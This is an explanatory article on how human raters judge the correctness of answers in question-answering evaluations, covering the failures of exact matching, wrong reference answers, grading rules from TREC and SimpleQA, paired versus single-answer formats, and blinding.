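# How human raters check whether answers are correct in question-answering evaluations

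## Why are people asked to check answers at all?

Question answering is the task of replying to a question in ordinary language. Researchers measure how well a system does this with a test set, which is a list of questions, each with a reference answer that the makers of the test recorded as correct. Marking is simple when the system picks from a list of options, but when it replies in its own words, someone has to decide whether the reply is right. In the field's early shared tests, people made that decision. At TREC-8, a 1999 competition for question-answering systems, assessors at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged 37,927 responses to 198 questions, according to *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day*. People who do this work are called raters, and their decision on whether an answer is right is called a correctness judgement. A preference judgement,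 by contrast, picks the better of two answers without deciding whether either is right.

That is a great deal of reading. The obvious way round it is to have a program compare each response with the reference answer.

### How text matching goes wrong

Natural Questions, a test set built from real Google searches, includes the question "where do the greasers live in the outsiders?", about S. E. Hinton's novel. The reference answer is "Tulsa, Oklahoma". In *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) asked five systems the question and had people mark the replies. One system replied "Tulsa, Oklahoma". Bing Chat wrote that the story takes place in Tulsa, Oklahoma in the 1960s and that the greasers live on the poorer East Side of town. The raters accepted both replies and one from GPT-4. They rejected the replies from GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT, which described the East Side without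 naming the city.

In exact matching, the traditional method, a program accepts a reply only if it is identical to a reference answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. It would pass the two-word reply but fail Bing Chat's, which gives the same answer with some context. A looser rule accepts any reply that contains the reference answer. It would pass Bing Chat's reply, but also an invented wrong one such as "They live in Oklahoma City, a long drive from Tulsa, Oklahoma". The two East Side replies are hard for people to judge too, because the greasers do live there. Whether such a reply counts as correct depends on how specific the rules require an answer to be.

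Reference answers can also be incomplete or wrong. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of each. For a question about Beijing's previous name, the reference answer is "Peking", so a matching program rejects "Jicheng", which is also correct. For a question about the largest ethnic group in Mexico, the reference answer is "K'iche" but the correct answer is "Mestizos", so a system scores only if it repeats the mistake. Wang and colleagues found one question whose entire reference answer was an opening bracket. They removed the question, since the looser rule would have accepted any reply containing that character.

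Longer lists of reference answers are only a partial solution. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe marking as deciding whether a reply belongs to the set of all correct answers to a question. Comparing strings is enough if that set has one member, but in natural language it usually contains too many paraphrases to list in advance. Multiple choice avoids this problem by offering one correct option, but it changes the task from producing an answer to recognising one. Chandak and colleagues trained a model on the answer options alone, without the questions, and it still picked the right option 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test where guessing yields 10%.

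Scores for partial similarity can also be misleading, because a reply can share most of its words with the reference answer and still contradict it. In *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers that differed in correctness and counted how often common scores ranked the more correct answer higher. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time. BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, did so 51.6% of the time, and BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of the words' meanings, did so 56.2% of the time.

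Matching usually errs by being too strict, though. On Natural Questions, Wang and colleagues found that between 96% and 99.8% of the replies that matching accepted were right by human judgement, depending on the system. But it rejected 19% to 24% of the replies that people accepted. If every system lost the same share of its correct answers this way, scores would be too low but the ranking would stay the same.

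### The 2023 re-evaluation

Kamalloo and colleagues tested whether it survives. They drew 301 questions at random from the 3,610 in the open-domain version of Natural Questions, where a system receives no passage to read the answer from. Twelve systems answered them. Ten searched Wikipedia and extracted or composed a short answer. The other two both used OpenAI's language model InstructGPT without searching. One gave the model only the question ("zero-shot"), and the other also gave it 64 sample questions and answers ("few-shot").

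After merging duplicates, Kamalloo and colleagues had 1,490 question-answer pairs. Two of the study's authors marked every pair as correct or incorrect. They did not know which system had produced an answer or whether it was the reference answer, and they could use a search engine. They disagreed on 202 pairs (13.6%), mostly where the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date. A third rater settled these disagreements. The team then added the accepted answers to the reference lists and recomputed each system's accuracy.

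| System | Exact matching | Place of 12 | Human judgement | Place of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMDR² (searches) | 53.2% | 1 | 73.1% | 2 (tied) |
| R2-D2 (searches) | 52.8% | 2 | 71.4% | 4 (tied) |
| DPR (searches) | 45.9% | 10 | 58.8% | 12 |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9% | 11 | 75.8% | 1 |
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6% | 12 | 71.4% | 4 (tied) |

Accuracy was 24 percentage points higher on average when people judged the answers than under exact matching, but the increase ranged from 12.9 points for DPR to 58.8 for zero-shot InstructGPT. The two versions of InstructGPT show why the ranking changed. The gap between them was 4.4 points under human judgment and 21.3 under exact matching, which partly measured style, probably because the sample answers had taught the few-shot version to be brief. Across all twelve systems, the human and exact-matching rankings had a Kendall correlation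 of only 0.23, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

The lead at the top of the human ranking is only about eight questions out of 301, too small to support a strong conclusion. The jump from last place to joint fourth is more meaningful. Wang and colleagues found a smaller change in ranking on a much larger sample of 3,081 questions, where ChatGPT came third of five by text matching and last by human judgement. They report two sets of human figures that differ by as much as five points for one system, but ChatGPT is last in both. Their verdicts are public, and *EVOUNA*, an AIMS catalogue entry at Stanford, lists a version with 5,162 questions.

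Kamalloo and colleagues' raters accepted 493 answers that exact matching rejected. Half of these meant the same as the reference answer but were worded differently, such as "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" where the reference was "1995". Another fifth answered questions with many valid answers, and 15% were either more precise or less precise than the reference, such as "1960" where the reference was "July 4, 1960". Better patterns can catch some of these answers. On an older test set whose reference answers are flexible search patterns, matching understated accuracy by about 10 points but did not change the order of the systems, except for the two InstructGPT versions.

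### Who does the marking now

In 2023 Kamalloo and colleagues concluded that there appeared to be "no substitute for human evaluation". They had tried using language models to grade answers in place of people, and the models accepted long, confident answers that were invented. Human raters had rejected 86 of zero-shot InstructGPT's answers, 47 of which contained claims that no source supported. When InstructGPT graded those 47, it accepted 30. GPT-4 accepted only nine, and later models continued to improve as graders.

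That conclusion no longer holds for short factual questions. By 2025, Chandak and colleagues had found that recent language models, even small ones, agreed with human graders about as well as two people agree with each other when the models had the reference answer to compare with, but poorly without it. Researchers now routinely grade answers by program. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text, a field where every answer has to be graded. Six used human labels and 61 used a program, most often a language model. Fourteen papers still used exact or near-exact matching, which was among the worst methods in Ilia and Aziz's own tests. Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, had people label 3,000 answers from newer, wordier models and found that a word-overlap score agreed with them 29% of the time, about as often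 as a grader that rejected every answer would have.

People are still needed to mark hard material, where no reference answer exists or judging a reply takes expertise, and to check automated graders. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), for example, a language model marked all the answers, and a person marked 50 from each system for each type of question. The two agreed on 98% to 100% of the answers both had marked. Such checks take little work, but only 14 of the 61 papers that used automated scoring in Ilia and Aziz's survey reported one.

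### The standard protocol

Kamalloo and colleagues showed their raters one answer at a time. Studies that compare two systems often show two answers together. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) followed most steps of this design with 149 practising US physicians in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, and many of the details below come from their study.

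1. **Sample the questions.** The organisers draw them at random from the kind of question they want the result to cover. Feng and colleagues took 100 real queries in each of 36 medical specialties from one week's traffic on OpenEvidence, a clinical AI tool, after excluding follow-up questions and queries in other languages.
2. **Collect the answers.** Every system receives the same questions, under settings that the organisers fix and write down.
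3. **Strip the sources.** The organisers hide which system wrote what, which is called blinding. Removing the name is seldom enough. In 2023 Bing Chat closed some replies with a list of web pages and an offer to say more, and any rater who had used it would have known it at once. Feng and colleagues displayed all answers in identical formatting and, for their main analysis, without citations.
4. **Set the order.** For each question, chance decides which answer appears as A and which as B. If raters lean towards one position, the lean then favours neither system in the long run.
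5. **Show the pair.** The rater sees the question with both answers, and may have a reference answer or a search engine to hand.
6. **Collect a label.** For a check of correctness the rater chooses one of four verdicts: only A is correct, only B is correct, both are, or neither is.
7. **Combine raters.** Several people label the same pair independently and the majority verdict stands, or a further rater settles disagreements. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) the organisers used majority votes, and first screened raters with four easy examples, turning away those who got too many wrong.
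8. **Compute the result.** The organisers translate A and B back into system names, work out how often each system was right, and attach a margin of error. Feng and colleagues got theirs by repeatedly resampling the questions. They also discarded 18 ratings that had taken under ten seconds.

### Correct is not the same as preferred

Feng and colleagues departed from this protocol at the sixth step. They asked "Which response is more factually accurate?", with choices from "A is much better" through "About equal" to "B is much better". This is a preference judgement, even though it is about accuracy.

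Suppose the question is how long Venus takes to orbit the sun. Answer A is "224.7 Earth days". Answer B is a well-written paragraph explaining that Venus is the second planet, that it spins backwards, and that it completes its orbit in 243 Earth days, which is in fact the time it takes to rotate. A rater who doesn't know the figure and is asked which answer is better has good reason to choose B, because it is fuller, more informative and mostly true. A rater who is asked whether each answer is correct has to find out the figure, and will conclude that only A is. The two questions can therefore lead careful raters to favour different answers.

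A preference also doesn't show how accurate either answer is. In Feng and colleagues' study, OpenEvidence won the accuracy comparison by 24.7 percentage points, wins minus losses. (The company also ran the survey, under a plan agreed with the researchers.) That margin is compatible with nearly all the answers being right, or with many being wrong and OpenEvidence's being less wrong. A rating of "about equal" could mean that both answers were sound or that both were dangerous. All four systems also had positive accuracy margins on the pairs where their answer was the longer one. Longer answers may contain more correct medicine, but the ratings alone cannot separate that from a liking for thoroughness.

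*It Matters How You Say It* (2026) gives more direct evidence that people don't always prefer what makes them more accurate. Participants judged information with the help of AI advice written in several rhetorical styles. The style they liked best did not significantly improve their accuracy after statistical correction, and the style that improved accuracy most ranked near the middle for preference. The study measured how advice affects its readers, so it applies to raters only by analogy.

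*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) asked 20 volunteers both kinds of question. They saw pairs of answers in random order and chose which answered the question better and, separately, which was more factually correct, with a tie allowed. The volunteers reported that some pairs had two very good answers and others had two very poor ones, but that they could not record this difference because both questions were comparative.

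## What counts as a correct answer?

Raters need a standard for marking answers, such as how exact a date must be or whether one false detail makes an otherwise correct answer wrong. The organisers choose this standard, and their choice partly determines the score. For example, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revised the test and replaced the exact figures in some reference answers with ranges. On the 1,073 questions in the revised test at that stage, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5% to 58.4%, although neither the questions nor the model had changed. Language models mark the answers in both versions, but their written instructions would work just as well for human raters.

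### How exact an answer must be

Suppose the question is when Joe Biden became US president, the reference answer is "Jan 20, 2021", and a system replies "2021". That is incorrect under the rules in *PEDANTS (Precise Evaluations of Diverse Answer Nominee Text for Skinflints)* by Li, Mondal and colleagues (2024). They took their rules largely from human quiz contests, including *Jeopardy!* and a US organiser of school and open tournaments, because contestants complain if judges are inconsistent. After dropping rules that only apply to spoken answers, such as what to do when a player pronounces "koan" as "cone", they had seven:

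- Widely known aliases are acceptable, such as "Joseph Biden" for "Joe Biden".
- Dates and numbers must be exact unless the question asks for an approximation.
- An answer may give less detail than the reference if it includes what the question requires.
- It may give more detail if nothing in it contradicts the question or the reference.
- Sharing many words with the reference is not enough. The meaning has to match.
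- Irrelevant or inaccurate descriptions are incorrect.
- A correct answer counts even if it is missing from the reference list.

These rules still leave a lot to judgement. If a question asks where the Eiffel Tower is and the reference answer is "France", then "Europe" is wrong, but it would be acceptable if the question setter wanted a continent. Not everyone applies the rule on dates, either. Kamalloo and colleagues' raters accepted a year alone in place of a full date.

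Ambiguity about what counts as correct is easier to remove when writing the question than when grading answers. Wei and colleagues told their question writers to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of "when". They also ruled out questions like "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?", because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both good answers, and had writers ask "which city" or "which company" instead. If the reference answer is more specific than the question, a reply only has to cover what the question asked. "San Francisco" is enough for the city where OpenAI has its headquarters, even if the reference adds "California".

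Numerical answers need a separate rule. In the original SimpleQA, a number must be correct to the last significant digit of the reference answer. If the reference is "120k", both "115k" and "124k" pass because they round to it. If the reference is 8,282 UN volunteers, "8,333" fails, though it is proportionally much closer to its reference than "115k" or "124k" is. Haas and colleagues instead gave each number its own range, with no leeway for counts up to 50, about 1% for most figures up to 10,000, and about 5% above that. Under this rule, "8,333" passes. The ranges can also be stricter than the original rule. The example in the revised instructions allows 118k to 122k for "120k", so "115k" and "124k" now fail.

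### Extra details, hedges and refusals

Language models often add other claims to the right answer. Suppose a system names Obama's two daughters correctly but gets one of their birthdays wrong. Haas and colleagues would count the answer as correct, because their rules ignore anything beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the reference. Under the instructions in *Cortex* (2026), which rewords the SimpleQA scheme, the answer would be incorrect because it adds a false claim. The lenient rule measures whether the system found the fact. The strict rule comes closer to measuring whether a reader could rely on the whole reply, but it is much more work for raters, who have to check every extra claim without help from the reference answer.

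Hedging raises a similar problem. Both versions of SimpleQA accept a reply that gives the right names, Malia and Sasha, and adds that the system isn't sure. Neither gives credit for a reply that offers three possible pairs of names, one of them right. The 2024 version marks that reply incorrect, while the 2025 revision marks it "not attempted" because the system never commits to an answer. Under the instructions in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), by contrast, the grader ignores any hedging words and treats even a random guess as an attempt.

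The "not attempted" category matters because marking answers only as correct or incorrect gives a refusal and an invented answer the same score of zero. In Wei and colleagues' results, GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 28.9%. But GPT-4o was wrong on 60.8% and Claude on only 36.1%, because Claude left about a third of the questions unanswered. Which model did better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer earns one point and a refusal none, Claude scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.38 points. Wei and colleagues also consider a penalty of nine points, under which a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its answers are right, and none of the models they tested reached that level.

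### Dates and ambiguous questions

The correct answer to "Who is the President of the United States?" depends on when someone asks. In the early TREC competitions, "Ronald Reagan" was correct if the system had found it in an article from 1987. From 2006, a question in the present tense referred to the date of the latest article in the collection (Dang, Lin and Kelly, 2006, *Overview of the TREC 2006 Question Answering Track*). Assessors called an answer "locally correct" if its own article supported it but a later one contradicted it, and only "globally correct" answers counted. Other questions took their date from their topic. If the topic was France winning the World Cup, the correct answer to a question about the French team's coach was Aimé Jacquet, who held the job in 1998.

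SimpleQA's question writers asked only for facts that do not change, such as a character's partner in a particular season of a television series. An evaluation that uses real queries can't limit itself to such facts, so its raters need to know the date the systems answered. Otherwise they may reject an answer that was correct at the time.

An ambiguous question can also lead a rater to reject a good answer. TREC assessors took a name to mean the most famous thing with that name, so they rejected answers about the Taj Mahal casino when a question asked about "the Taj Mahal". More generally, NIST, the US standards institute that ran the competition, required answers to match the assessor's own reading of the question. This rule is reasonable for the Taj Mahal, but less so when two readings are equally natural. Organisers can then accept an answer to either reading, drop the question, or tell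 both the systems and the raters which reading is intended.

Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Evaluations*, studied what happens when evaluators get more context. They first had GPT-4o classify 3,580 queries from five sets that researchers use to compare language models. It classified 2% as ambiguous because they had more than one meaning, such as "What is a transformer?", and 18% as lacking essential information, such as "What is the best team in the league?" The team then added follow-up questions and answers that specified what the user wanted. With this context, people comparing two responses agreed with each other about 3 to 5 percentage points more often, and the winning model could change. These people judged which response they preferred, mostly on open-ended queries, so the effect on judging whether short factual answers are correct may well be smaller.

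### Three rating schemes

Until 2001, TREC systems could return a snippet of text that contained the answer somewhere. Asked which US river is known as the Big Muddy, one returned "Known; Mississippi; US,; Minnesota;Gulf Mexico", and the assessors accepted it. In 2002 NIST began to require exact answers, each with a document to support it. Voorhees, in *Evaluating the Evaluation*, defines the four grades that assessors then used:

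- **Correct:** the response is exactly a correct answer, and the document supports it.
- **Inexact:** the response contains a correct answer that the document supports, but it also has extra words or lacks part of the answer.
- **Unsupported:** the response contains a correct answer, but the document does not support it.
- **Wrong:** the response contains no correct answer, or does not respond to the question.

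Only correct responses counted towards the score. Each grade describes a single answer, whereas the four-way label in the standard protocol records which of two answers are correct. Assessors did not always apply the grades in the same way. When asked who Tom Cruise was married to, some accepted "Kidman" and others required "Nicole Kidman", while some rejected "actress Nicole Kidman" as inexact. Assessors in the TREC-8 study of disagreement had differed over similar details.

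Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, broke the decision into smaller steps. Their raters saw a question, a passage from Wikipedia, the reference answer and a system's answer, and replied yes or no to these questions:

1. Is the system's answer completely different from the reference? If so, the rater stops here.
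2. Would it tell the person asking at least as much, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous? If so, the rater stops here.
3. Does it remove important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive information?

An answer is equivalent to the reference if the rater says no to the first question and yes to the second. Raters use the last two questions to record what is wrong with answers that are not equivalent. The test works in one direction only, because an answer can improve on the reference. For example, the reference answer to why Warsaw has so many plant species was just "location". A system that explained what was special about the location got full credit, but if that explanation were the reference, a system that replied "location" would not. Bulian and colleagues first tried a shorter second question, which asked only whether one answer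 could replace the other, but it often confused raters. With the longer wording, raters judged that 55% of the answers that did not exactly match a reference were equivalent to it.

SimpleQA grades each answer as correct, incorrect, or not attempted. An answer is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it, and incorrect if it contradicts the reference. An answer that does neither is graded as not attempted.

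An example from *Evaluation of Resources for Question Answering Evaluation* (Lin, 2005) shows how far the schemes can differ. The question is who the first black heavyweight champion was, and the reference answer is "Jack Johnson". The system in Lin's example gives that answer, but cites an article that mentions Johnson without saying that he was the first. The other three answers in the table are invented. Two of them name Johnson and come with an article that says he was the first, but one of those two gives a false date, since Johnson won the title in 1908.

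| Answer | TREC grades | Bulian and colleagues | SimpleQA, 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Jack Johnson", citing the article in Lin's example | Unsupported | Equivalent | Correct |
| "Jack Johnson, who won the title in 1915" | Inexact | Not equivalent (adds misleading information) | Correct |
| "Either Jack Johnson or Joe Louis" | Wrong | Not equivalent (adds misleading information) | Not attempted |
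| "I don't know" | Wrong | Not equivalent (completely different) | Not attempted |

A system that gave these four answers would get none right under the TREC grades, one under Bulian and colleagues' scheme and two under SimpleQA's. The TREC grade for "Either Jack Johnson or Joe Louis" is the least certain mark in the table. The reply counts as wrong because NIST did not allow "answer stuffing", but an assessor could also have called it inexact.

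### Matching, support and truth

The marks differ partly because the graders check different things. SimpleQA's grader checks whether an answer matches the reference. TREC assessors also checked whether the cited document supported it. Neither is the same as checking whether the answer is true. "Jack Johnson" is true and matches the reference, but the article in Lin's example does not support it. An article from 1987 supports "Ronald Reagan", but that answer was no longer true in 2006. "K'iche" is a false answer to the question about Mexico's largest ethnic group, but it matches the reference because the reference is wrong.

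A system's score can depend heavily on whether its answers must be supported by a document. At TREC-9, in 2000, NIST reported a strict score that treated unsupported answers as wrong and a lenient one that treated them as correct. Lin cites a system that found answers on the web and then looked for documents in the TREC collection to support them. It found none for about a quarter of its otherwise correct answers, so its lenient score would be about a third higher than its strict one.

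When answers must be supported, a true answer can score worse than no answer. Some TREC questions had no answer in the document collection, and the correct response to these was "NIL". Under NIST's *TREC 2006 Question Answering Track Guidelines* (2006), "NIL" remained the correct response even if a system returned a true answer that its document did not support. This rule makes sense in a test of searching a fixed collection, or when readers will rely on the citations, but it would be strange for a system that answers from memory.

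Raters therefore need to know which of the three they are checking and have the means to check it. A rater who sees only the question, the reference answer and the reply can judge whether the reply matches the reference answer. To judge whether the reply is true, the rater needs expertise or a search engine. If raters only check for a match, their verdicts can be no better than the reference answers.

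### When the reference answer is wrong

For SimpleQA, two people had to arrive at the same reference answer independently. Wei and colleagues then had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of those answers as incorrect. The team found that the grader had made a mistake in 15 of these cases and the third person in 13. The other 28 came from real faults, such as ambiguous questions or reputable sources that disagreed, so the team estimated the error rate at about 3%. This check could miss an error that all three people had taken from the same source, and Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

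Haas and colleagues later reviewed 1,218 SimpleQA questions and removed 145 of them, or 12%, because they were ambiguous or their sources conflicted. That rate is four times the first estimate, but the two can't be compared directly because the team had by then deliberately favoured questions that leading models got wrong, and a model will usually "fail" a question whose reference answer is wrong.

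Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, selected its questions in the same way. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the test's contributors, reports that a question went on to human review only if leading models had failed it. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for research, used human reviewers and AI to check biology and chemistry questions against published literature. It found that about 29% had incorrect or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong or misleading*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. Scale AI later ran its own checks and found 18%.

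Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited the whole test in *HLE-Verified*. Outside experts judged each question, its reference answer and the accompanying explanation. Several AI models also tried each question eight times, to find consistent disagreements with the reference answer, and in-house experts made the final decision. They kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The 27% kept unchanged is not the share of reference answers that were right, since some revisions changed only the explanation, and "uncertain" often meant that the reviewers lacked the expertise or evidence to decide.

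The corrections still had a large effect, raising most models' scores by 7 to 10 percentage points. On items where the question or reference answer had changed, scores rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. The ranking of the seven models with published scores stayed the same, except that the corrections broke a tie. These results call for some caution because Zhai and colleagues also used AI models to suggest repairs, so the corrected answers may lean towards what models tend to say.

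Other audits suggest that error rates vary widely by subject and by test. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam had a wrong or physically impossible reference answer. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, the reference answer to one on metal fatigue assumed a maximum of ten million load cycles, but one million is equally standard. In 15 Arabic test sets, the auditors for *Jais 3* (2026) examined only the questions that at least one strong model had got wrong. They removed 5.3% of the sets' 69,168 questions, ranging from 0.6% of one set to 18.2% of another. The most common fault was a wrong reference answer. Because the auditors skipped questions on which every model matched the reference answer, they would have missed any reference errors that all the models repeated.

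One round of corrections rarely finds every error. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an expert found 16 more invalid questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, after other researchers had revised it. Errors also spread when test makers reuse old reference answers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mistakes from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro in newer tests made this way. Raters therefore need a way to report that a reference answer looks wrong. If the report is correct, the organisers should correct the reference and re-mark every system's answer to that question, including answers that had matched the mistake.

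## Should raters see one answer or two, and should they know the source?

Kamalloo and colleagues showed raters one answer at a time, while the standard protocol shows two. Raters can judge each answer separately in both setups, but seeing a second answer affects what they notice.

### What a second answer adds

Suppose a system is asked what year the Eiffel Tower opened and replies "1887", the year construction began. A rater who sees only that reply may find it plausible and accept it. If the rater also sees a second answer, "1889", which is correct, they know that the two can't both be right and which fact to look up. Seeing two answers helps most when there is no reference answer, because a rater who has one can already see that "1887" conflicts with it.

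Pairs also make it easier for raters to judge both systems by the same reading of a question. Paris has about two million inhabitants if the question means the city, and more than ten million if it means the whole urban area. A rater who sees both figures together has to decide whether both readings are acceptable, while one who sees them on different days may apply a different reading each time without noticing. Organisers who prefer single answers can get part of this benefit by giving the same rater every answer to a question, so that differences in strictness between raters don't favour one system.

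The drawback of showing two answers together is that a rater's judgment of one may depend on the other. The answer "1960" may look fine by itself, careless next to "July 4, 1960", and rather good next to "1975", although under a fixed rule it should get the same mark each time.

Two answers can also share an error. If both systems name the wrong ethnic group as Mexico's largest, the rater sees no disagreement to prompt a check and may even take the agreement as confirmation. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are not independent. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) found that eight of the ten models tested strayed from expert reference answers on much the same questions, with correlations above 0.85 between the models. This doesn't prove that the models made identical mistakes, but it suggests that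 agreement between two models is weak evidence that their answers are correct.

### Two studies that compared the formats

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had professional translators check the output of ten translation systems in three formats. In the first, they saw one translation and marked each error with its type and severity. In the second, they did the same for two translations side by side. In the third, they saw two translations and only said which was better, or that they were about the same. They checked 377 news passages translated from Chinese into English and 104 from English into German. The same three people checked each translation in all three formats. The Chinese-to-English results below cover only 220 passages, because they leave out those checked by one translator who marked far more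 errors than the others.

| Measure | One translation, marking errors | Two translations, marking errors | Two translations, choosing the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between translators, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement between translators, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |
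| Shared errors marked alike, Chinese–English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Shared errors marked alike, English–German | 45% | 79% | – |
| Time per translation | Baseline | About 20% more | About 60% less |

Agreement was modest in every format, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The largest change was in how translators treated a mistake that appeared in both translations. When they saw one translation at a time, they often marked the mistake in one and missed it in the other, which creates a false difference between the systems.

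Some of that improvement may have another cause. The single annotations date from 2023 and the paired ones from 2024, so the translators had gained experience and may have remembered some of the texts. Consistency also rose by about 20 points between Chinese–English systems that were never shown together. If experience explains all of that rise, seeing both outputs at once accounts for about half of the 41-point gain for systems that were shown together.

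Accuracy errors bear most directly on correctness. In the Chinese–English material, translators marked about a quarter fewer errors in total when they saw pairs, but they marked more major accuracy errors (3,027, up from 2,120). Part of the increase came from errors that translators had earlier classed as style or terminology. But when Song and colleagues reviewed 50 passages from one system, they found many accuracy errors that translators had not marked at all when they saw one translation at a time. They suggest that pairs help most when only one of the two translations contains the error, as in the Eiffel Tower example. The English–German material showed almost no increase in major accuracy errors.

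There is also some evidence that a translation's average score depends little on which other translation is shown beside it. Translators scored GPT-4's German translations once beside those of an online translation system and once beside a human's, and the error scores were nearly the same, at −0.29 and −0.31 (lower is better). But these are averages for one system, and shifts in opposite directions on individual passages would cancel out. The format did affect one close comparison, in which the human translation beat GPT-4's by 0.08 when translators saw one at a time and by only 0.01 when they saw both together.

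Of the three formats, marking errors in pairs is most like judging whether two answers are correct, because the rater gives each translation its own verdict. Choosing the better translation is a preference judgement, so its speed is not a good reason to use it for checking facts. Translators could also check against the original text. A rater with no reference answer might gain more from seeing a second answer, but might also be more easily misled by it.

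Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, found no clear advantage in showing raters two replies together. Between them, 33 people on a graduate computer science course judged two replies to each of 720 prompts, with two people judging each item. In one task, they rated each reply from 1 to 5. In the other, at a different time, they saw both replies and chose the better one or neither. The two raters had the same preference 54% of the time when it was inferred from their separate ratings, and 59% of the time when they chose directly. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.38 and 0.40.

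However, when Dsouza and Kovatchev compared each person's answers across the two tasks, the preference was the same in only 60% of cases. In 28% the person had a preference in only one task, and in 12% the preference reversed. The format doesn't explain all of this inconsistency, since people also contradict themselves when they repeat the same task. The instructions also deliberately left "quality" undefined, so a person could value helpfulness in one task and caution in the other. A rule about whether a date is right leaves much less room for such differences, so the 60% figure is probably a poor guide to factual marking.

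For checking correctness, the evidence mildly favours showing answers in pairs and asking for a separate verdict on each, especially when there is no reference answer. Organisers can test whether the pairing affects verdicts by showing some answers twice, with different companions and to different raters, or by having some raters mark a random sample singly, and then checking whether the verdicts change. Raters who mark answers singly may still make comparisons, because they may remember the previous answer to the same question.

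### What blinding hides, and from whom

Blinding requires at least removing names, logos and identifying file names. The random order in the standard protocol also helps, because if one system were always A, a rater who recognised it once could identify it for the rest of the session.

Some organisers also hide from raters that an AI wrote any of the answers. *A No-Code, Guideline-Based Custom GPT Outperforms Cardiologists in Response Quality* did this when comparing an AI tool's answers with those of heart specialists. Raters who don't know that a study compares people with machines have less reason to try to spot the machine's answers.

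People who settle disagreements between raters, or decide which ratings to discard, also have expectations that can lead them to favour a system without meaning to. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by deciding which participants to exclude before they analysed the results and without knowing which experimental group each person was in.

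The experiment by Morabito and colleagues also shows the kind of expectation that blinding removes. Each of 162 people read a description of one of six language models and then used that model. The description was either accurate or made the model seem stronger or weaker than it was. Before using the model, people who had read the flattering description rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read the unflattering one. The gap narrowed after three tasks but did not close, although the quality of the work depended only on which model people had used. The experiment measured general impressions of a model rather than ratings of particular answers, but a rater who has heard that one company's model is the best would bring a similar expectation to a comparison that shows the models' names.

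### The same text with different labels

In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to a correctness check. They asked 505 people to rate the logical accuracy of comments on news articles, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person saw 32 comments, half of which contained a fallacy, such as arguing that a practice must be right because it is traditional. One group read that a human had written the comments, another that an AI had, and a third read nothing about the source. Two more groups read that a human and an AI had worked together, with the human leading in one group and the AI in the other.

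Flawed comments scored 2.40 on average with no label, 2.53 with the AI label and 3.35 with the human label. Sound comments averaged 3.84 and scored about the same under every label. The AI label therefore made little difference, but the human label made people more lenient towards flawed comments and cut the gap between sound and flawed comments from about 1.4 points to about 0.5. People told that a human had written the comments, alone or with AI help, also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they checked less carefully.

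Labels can also affect comparisons between two texts. In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took English translations of passages the French writer Raymond Queneau wrote in different styles, and had GPT-4 write a rival version of each. They asked 556 people which version better matched the intended style. People chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time with no labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% when the labels were swapped. Style has no agreed standard, so labels can sway people more than when they can look up a fact.

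Labels can still matter when people are asked about accuracy, though, if they judge by impression. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports that, in a survey of 3,861 British adults, labeling a news article as generated by ChatGPT lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale.

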